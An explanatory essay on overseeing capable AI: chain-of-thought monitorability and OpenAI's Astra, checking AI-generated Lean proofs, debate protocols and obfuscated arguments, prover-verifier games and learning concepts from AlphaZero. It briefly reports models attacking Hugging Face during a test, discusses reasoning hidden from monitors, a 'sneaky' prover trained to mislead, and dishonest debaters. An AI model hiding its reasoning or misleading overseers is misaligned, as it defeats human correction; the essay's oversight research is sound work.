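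Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that in some studies looped models matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power, which explains their appeal. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so his description of a looped model whose only readable output is its final answer does not fit it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* more accurately describes the change as letting a model compute for longer before each token of its chain of thought, which could make the text sparser without eliminating it.

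Critics of Astra's design worry about both this model and later ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the technique was potentially reckless. He pointed out that after OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, investigators had few ways to work out what had happened other than reading the models' written reasoning. Several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI did not.

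OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that do not depend on architectural changes. The company said it was confident that the architecture had not caused the shift in Astra's monitorability.

The tests without written reasoning do not show which explanation is correct. Astra improved most on tasks that need many dependent steps (such as following a trail of references), as one would expect from additional depth. But a model could also improve on these tasks by learning better shortcuts, and outsiders do not know how many times Astra repeats its layers.

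### OpenAI's study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provided better evidence in November. According to Inc. Russia, the study followed changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Its two indirect measures were how well a model solves problems without any written reasoning and how well it can shape its written reasoning on request. The second, called controllability, is the subject of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

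The study found that some changes of architecture do improve reasoning without text. So does a lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model as it stands before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower perplexity. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

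The critics were right that architecture can affect how much a model can do without writing. OpenAI's claim about Astra could still be true, because an architectural change could increase that ability without causing the measured decline. Pachocki was also right that the problem would exist without looping, since ordinary progress in prediction has the same effect. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. If the relationship between perplexity and reasoning without text holds, OpenAI's recent models would have become better at such reasoning even with a standard architecture.

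Neither measure shows what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may still write them out, and Inc. Russia reports that models with more control over their text were not always better at getting past monitors. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

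Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that builds the models. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies give outside experts the unredacted results of such experiments. The experts would also run their own tests of how architecture and training affect monitorability and publish their findings regularly, perhaps every six months.

### Keeping more of the reasoning in the text

An architecture can also do roughly the opposite of looping. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a model that can stop its calculation at an intermediate layer and is rewarded in training for stopping early. Each forward pass then uses only about as much computation as the next token requires, so the model has to write down more of its longer reasoning.

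Additional training may make written reasoning easier to monitor without a new architecture. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They use mutual information, which measures how much reading the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about that output. Suppose two answers to a question seem equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the text makes a reader 90% sure of one of them, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text supplied 0.53 bits. They tested this reward on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, one of them by compressing it, and monitorability improved in all three. But the reward does not directly check that the text matches the internal computation. A chain of thought that only announced the answer could also be very informative about the output.

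Another option already available to developers is to use a smaller model and let it write more. OpenAI trained a series of models whose amount of pre-training varied by a factor of about 100. It found that a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The developer gives up a little capability and pays for more computing, and users may wait longer for an answer. OpenAI calls the extra cost a monitorability tax.

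## Whether checking every step amounts to understanding

The correctness of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how anyone found it, so a proof avoids one weakness of a model's written reasoning. If logic lets people share any reasoning, as Frege's view suggests, people should understand machines best in mathematics. But when AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026, mathematicians struggled to read the proofs, even though computers could check them.

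### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and the most popular one is Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps.

An author can state in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing that if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. The proof sets k = m + n and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is in Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and theorems. The kernel confirms that the rule applies and gives what the statement requires.

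The kernel applies the same checks to every proof, so a proof from an unreliable language model is as trustworthy as one from a careful professor if it passes. Programmers have also written kernels in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. But people still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant, and a successful check doesn't show why the statement is true.

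### Whether the statement is the right one

Formal statements can differ from the intended ones in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. An author who forgets this may prove something other than what she had in mind.

The mistake can also be in the original problem. In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its AI system had solved problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A proof checker had verified the result. But Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important hypothesis in two of them. The system had correctly proved the version without that hypothesis, which is easier because it follows from a known theorem.

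This is easier to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function and is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis states that every input at which this function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of 1/2. Mathlib's version of the statement is only a few lines long. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it in a journal the year before a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof, so the statement his proof had to match was already public.

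Readers can still be misled when they have a written paper as well as the Lean code. OpenAI released both in September for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the code often puts stronger conditions on the functions involved than the paper does, so the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, who led this work, thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, which would mean that mathematicians are reading a proof that computers haven't verified.

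### A theorem and the reason for it

Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, could cover the 62 squares that remain. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person might notice that every domino covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it.

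Both methods establish the result, but only the second predicts new cases. Someone who knows the second method can see at once that removing any other two squares of the same colour would also make the task impossible, while someone with only the computer's report would have to run the program again.

The four-colour theorem made philosophers take this difference seriously. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in every map. A computer spent about 1,200 hours checking that none of them could appear in a smallest map that needed a fifth colour.

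In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had previously expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could look one over and check it as a whole. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of the four-color proof. He imagined a community on Mars that trusts a brilliant mathematician named Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form. It is more reasonable because there is good evidence that computers are reliable, but this evidence comes from experience, as in the natural sciences.

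Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability matters because it lets people check a proof, but it isn't part of what makes something a proof. If a machine provides another way to check, the concept of proof stays the same. Teller's view fits what happened later, when Georges Gonthier produced a version of the four-colour proof that a proof assistant could check from beginning to end. This removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem, though it made the long case analysis no easier for a person to take in.

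In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour proof reflected a desire to understand why the theorem is true, as well as to know that it is. He thought doubt had never been the main issue. He took the goal of mathematics to be human understanding, and showed how varied it can be by listing ways to think of a derivative, such as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object and what a curve looks like under a powerful microscope. A mathematician who knows only the formal definition can check proofs about derivatives, but will find it harder to think of new ones.

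Thurston also recalled that early in his career he proved theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) faster than he explained his methods. Other mathematicians left the field, partly because they expected him to solve all the good problems. He concluded that they had wanted his way of thinking more than his results, and he later spent far more time teaching it.

People can gain understanding by writing a formal proof themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to validate and clarify a complicated new proof. The volunteers had to break the argument into small pieces and ask him about the unclear ones. Scholze later wrote that this had taught him what made his proof work. If an AI system writes the formal proof instead, perhaps nobody gains that understanding.

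### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of related results, chosen from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

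Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported in October that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI planned to add more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November. People have to check the rest by reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

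Mathematicians disagreed about how readable the manuscripts were. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other mathematicians better. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven that seemed important. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. People edited the text of at least one major result, on the zeta function, to make it more readable, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

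*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the model must be good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. That is some evidence of accuracy, but people can find errors only in papers they have managed to read. Reading is slow even for experts working on a single result. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, but kept it private. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

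### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. Sutherland separately confirmed that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude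 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Two comparison tools showed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. There is now very little reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

People know much less about why the Riemann hypothesis is true. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said nobody yet fully understands the proof. Alpöge admitted that he had presented the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He also said that the code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He first claimed that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke.

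Experts have some starting points for understanding the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a note in which Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, a known way to prove an analogous result in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a zero counts. Multiplicity is hard to reproduce among the whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with a surprising suggestion for how to imitate it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods.

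The code should also get shorter. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team reduced it to about 76,000 lines, though this figure comes from a single newspaper article. Someone reading a line a minute, eight hours a day with no days off, would need about 97 years for the original and about five months for the shorter version. A written proof might be shorter still. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human-written proof is called the de Bruijn factor (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). If that factor were 10 here, the shorter version would correspond to a written proof of 190 pages, at 40 lines a page.

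In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The rules predate AI proofs, but the waiting period would give mathematicians time to produce an explanation.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, emphasise that proofs have traditionally given mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. A number theorist who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean check trusts other people or a program, much as Tymoczko's Martians trusted Simon. But calling the result empty seems too harsh. Many theorems assume the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them. The proof also gives researchers their first correct argument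 for the hypothesis to study.

### Shorter proofs in stronger systems

Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly, but some theorems have no short proof from a given set of axioms. Gödel announced a result about this in *On the Length of Proofs* (1936). The idea is easiest to see with a sentence that refers to its own proofs. Let S be a consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

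1. Suppose G did have such a short proof. Anyone could check mechanically that it was a proof of G and count its symbols, so S could also prove that G is false. S would then contradict itself. Since S is consistent, G has no short proof, which means that G is true.
2. S can still prove G the slow way, by listing every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none is a proof of G. By the first step, any proof of G in S has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than anyone could write down.
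3. Now add to S the axiom that S is consistent. The stronger system can use the reasoning in the first step as its proof, which takes a few pages.

Gödel's result is more general. For any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, the shortest proof of some theorem is n symbols long in a suitably stronger system but longer than f(n) symbols in the weaker one.

Logicians construct sentences like G for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that the Riemann hypothesis lacks a short proof. But it complicates the idea that people could follow any valid argument if someone broke it into small enough steps. A machine might give a one-page proof from a principle people have not accepted, when a proof from principles they do accept would be too long to write down. An overseer would then have to decide whether to trust the new principle, and a proof assistant could not decide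 that for her.

### A thousand steps by hand

Without a proof assistant, checking a long argument is also unreliable. Suppose a referee judges each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and that a mistake on one step doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The probability that she judges all 1,000 steps of a proof correctly is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. To raise this to 99%, she could make only about one mistake in every 100,000 steps.

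A second referee would help a great deal if the two made independent mistakes. Both would then misjudge a given step only once in a million times, and the chance that they never both misjudged the same step would rise to 99.9%. They would still have to work out who was right whenever they disagreed. In practice, referees tend to find the same steps convincing, so their mistakes are not independent.

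Mathematicians do better than this calculation suggests because they don't rely only on checking steps. They try a result on simple examples and ask whether it conflicts with other theorems. Thurston thought mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about its ideas, and less because they check formal arguments. If he was right, a referee who doesn't understand a proof is worse at finding its errors.

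### Following one branch of an argument

Most questions that overseers face have no formal statement. An engineer deciding whether a software update is safe can't prove in Lean that no customer will misuse it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue about such questions in front of a human judge. Training would reward each system for winning.

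Suppose the full case for the update has about a million steps. One debater claims that the update is safe and divides this into two smaller claims, perhaps that it protects users' data and that it doesn't interrupt the service. The opponent chooses the claim it thinks is false. The first debater divides that claim in two, and they continue until they reach something the judge can check directly. Each choice discards half of the remaining argument, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so about 20 choices are enough.

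If the update is unsafe and each division is valid, at least one of the two smaller claims is false each time. An opponent who always knows which claim is false can lead the judge to a step that is clearly wrong. If every step is true, the opponent can't find a false one. A judge who is right 99.9% of the time has a 98% chance of making 20 correct decisions in a row, but would almost certainly make a mistake if she checked a million steps.

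Irving and colleagues also described the advantage using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. A judge with limited time who hears one argument can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with evidence that is quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that probably contains much harder problems. In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen randomly and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

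Even a debate that works perfectly may teach the judge little about the subject. She has followed one branch of the argument and believes the rest because a capable opponent chose not to attack it. She may be right to approve the update, but she couldn't explain to a colleague why it is safe.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate also depends on the opponent knowing where the flaw is. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side knows which step is wrong.

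For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes of about equal size. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. She splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. Her opponent can run a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, so he doesn't know which half to choose. After about 1,000 rounds of splitting and guessing, he reaches a single number that almost certainly isn't a divisor, and the judge sees that the dishonest debater was right about it.

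In this case the opponent could have run the fast test for the judge, but many questions have no such test. Without one, he might tell the judge that the argument must be wrong somewhere. She can't accept this as a general objection, because a dishonest opponent could say the same of any long, sound argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

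Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 claims are all true. An estimator that suspects a hidden flaw can give each claim a probability of 99.9%. If it treats the claims as independent, it gives the conclusion a probability of only 37%, by the same calculation as for the referee. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't show which of these estimates is too low, so it can't use the confusing argument to win.

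But an honest prover with 1,000 true but uncertain claims could lose in the same way. The protocol therefore assumes that honest provers can find stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities barely affect the conclusion. A case for the update that rests on ten separate safety tests, any eight of which would be enough, is stable, whereas an argument that fails if any one of its thousand steps fails is not. The guarantee also requires the estimator to have about as much computing power as the prover, and the judge to be reliable about the simple claims at the end. Nobody has shown that most true answers to difficult practical questions have stable arguments.

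### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, a strong model learns to convince a weaker one. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They repeated three kinds of training:

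- A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

The verifier learns from the sneaky prover's solutions which tricks work on it, so it becomes harder to fool. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a stricter verifier would accept.

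Kirchner and colleagues also gave the solutions to people who had little time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to judge, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes. However, the model trained for legibility gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained solely to be correct, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

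These results are encouraging because no person took part in the training, yet what convinced a small model also helped people. But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure also produced a system better at misleading them. The researchers also needed the right answers to train the models, and these are easy to get for school mathematics but hard to get for the questions on which overseers most need help. The evaluators only had to judge whether each solution was correct, so the study doesn't show whether they could have solved a similar problem afterwards.

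Later work has changed how the models interact. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, lets a weak verifier question stronger provers over several rounds instead of reading a finished solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. This should preserve accuracy, but the rewritten solution may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. Someone reading a solution to a mathematics problem can ignore the difference if the new solution is correct, but an engineer who wants to know why a system deleted a file can't, because an account that justifies the deletion may leave out the actual reason.

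## Whether people can learn concepts from machines

Someone who has checked a machine's proof may be no better at solving the next problem. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, thought that the best learning programs should also improve the people who use them. In 1988 he distinguished three standards, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as follows:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
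- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than she would have by studying the data alone.

*Learning to Play* (2026) rates most modern machine learning as weak by these standards, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Explicit rules alone do not meet the highest standard. Early learning programs for chess endgames produced decision trees, which anyone can read one question at a time, but the trees were so complicated that chess experts struggled to understand them.

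Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first ultra-strong learner in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning: Comprehensibility of Programs Learned with ILP* (2018). In inductive logic programming (ILP), a program searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples it has seen and none of the negative ones. The concept they tested was relational, meaning it depended on how things were connected, as "grandparent" does. People could not work it out from the examples, but they could apply it correctly after reading the program's learned definition.

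### When explanations made people worse

Michie's standard allows for failure, because a person's performance can also fall. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation as

effect = (average accuracy with the explanation) − (average accuracy without it)

and found cases in which it was negative.

Their first three trials used noughts and crosses and showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

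A learning program found rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The researchers taught every participant that a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. This makes the rule for winning in two moves short. The player must make two pairs, because the opponent can block only one, and leave the opponent with no pairs. The rule for three moves is longer, because the player must make a single pair and check that she can then reach a position that satisfies the two-move rule.

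Ai and colleagues tested whether explanations based on a program's rules helped people find winning moves in a game. Everyone answered 15 questions, studied nine examples with the correct moves marked, and then answered rotated or flipped versions of the same questions. One group also saw explanations of the moves in words and pictures. The researchers compared 29 people from each group, all with middling scores at the start. The group with explanations did better on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and worse on three-move wins (p = 0.005), with no clear difference on one-move wins.

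Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if people can learn the rule and using it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. The one-move rule doesn't save effort, because following it only means looking for a winning move, which the player would have done anyway.

To judge whether people can learn a rule, they count how many rules of the same length a learner might have to consider. For a rule with n clauses, the count is

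mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. Here m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each additional clause multiplies the possibilities by 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 rules and four allow about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses, which allow about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues think that participants learned part of this rule and played worse for relying on it.

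This explanation is plausible, but the limits come from participants' own descriptions of their strategies. People recruited online rarely described more than two clauses, and students rarely described more than four. The limits are therefore based on the same experiment they are supposed to explain, and only one rule exceeded them.

People may be able to learn a long rule if they learn its parts first. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) points out that reusing a concept already learned makes the next rule shorter. The wording of an explanation also matters, and Ai and colleagues adjusted theirs by hand. According to *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations generated by language models are not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

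### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

The researchers in these studies already understood what they were teaching. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find and teach chess concepts that AlphaZero had but people lacked (C_M \ C_H). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many human concepts in the network.

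They extracted candidates in four steps:

1. Find positions in which AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it prefer different moves. These positions are likely to involve something the program learned late in training.
2. For each position, take the continuation that AlphaZero prefers and several worse ones that its search also explored.
3. Look for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the good continuation from the bad ones. If z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the good continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the list for a bad one, then v · z⁺ₜ should be higher than v · z⁻ₜ at every t. The method favours a v with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.
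4. Search for other positions in which the same v separates good continuations from bad ones. These positions, called prototypes, serve as examples of the concept.

Suppose a network had only three activations, (2, 5, 1) in the good continuation and (2, 1, 3) in the bad one. The direction v = (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 1, so the candidate concept would be whatever the middle activation represents. A concept may also be something AlphaZero chooses moves to prevent, in which case the good continuation should score lower.

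Schut and colleagues searched two late layers, where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain more information than human games. In one of them, it took 8,269 independent directions to describe positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 to describe positions from grandmasters' games.

### Two filters

The researchers then tested whether another network could learn each candidate. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the teacher on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

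The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each v from the main directions in human games, and then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was more accurate for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

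The novelty filter compares games, so it may count an idea as new even if grandmasters already know it. They might seldom have a chance to use the idea, or they might avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. But the players' reactions suggest that at least some of the ideas were unfamiliar.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts. They tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or descriptions of the concepts, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

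| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be consistent with 7 of 16.) Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king position, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they would not normally combine them in this way. The grandmaster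 solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues admit it is unclear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. If the grandmaster did learn it, he learned something that neither he nor they could state precisely. Such knowledge could be enough for an overseer who has to recognise new cases, but not for one who has to justify her decision to others.

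The study is too small to show which concepts the players learned. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. With four puzzles before a lesson and four after, a player whose chance of solving each puzzle rose from 25% to 50% would still show no improvement about a third of the time. A player whose chance stayed at 25% would appear to improve about as often.

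The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This standard error seems too low, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85. The evidence of an overall improvement is therefore weaker than the paper suggests, though an improvement is still likely.

A larger problem is that the paper describes no control group of players. The grandmasters might have improved through practice alone, or because AlphaZero's solutions had taught them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it, since they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. They could have checked by giving other grandmasters solutions to random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student network. They describe the study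 as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides much more data, though not from a controlled teaching experiment. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Scientific American reports that the quality of human moves was fairly steady for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves. Before AlphaGo's victories, such moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better play.

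The programs probably caused much of this improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to an open-source program of the same type. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Go players do not seem to have improved just from seeing a superhuman program's moves. The improvement came about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, as Karlsson points out in a blog post, and coincided with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), Shin and two colleagues analysed 1.3 million moves and found that professionals learned once they could observe the AI's reasoning as well as its moves. A program like Leela Zero can display its candidate moves, the predicted continuation of the game and each side's estimated chances of winning.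 This is a record of its search and does not explain why the network values a position as it does.

The delay could be explained by players either understanding the program's moves or imitating them. AlphaGo's published games covered relatively few positions, whereas a player with her own program can ask for the best move in any position and memorise it. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 749,190 moves and found the largest improvements early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions. They note that uncertainty is highest early on, so advice may be most useful then. But the opening is also the easiest part to memorise, because the same positions recur in many games. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the hypothesis that people copy the program's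 solutions and then keep using them.

The increase in new moves doesn't settle whether players have learned concepts either, since a move no person has played before may come straight from a program. Games in which the opponent leaves the program's recommended line early would be more informative. A player who had only memorised the line would lose most of her advantage in those games, while one who understood its purpose should keep some of it. The study of grandmasters came closer to such a test because its final puzzles were new to them.

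### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, which may work only for people who already know a subject extremely well. Others may need a name for what they are learning. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* calls for new words that are general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

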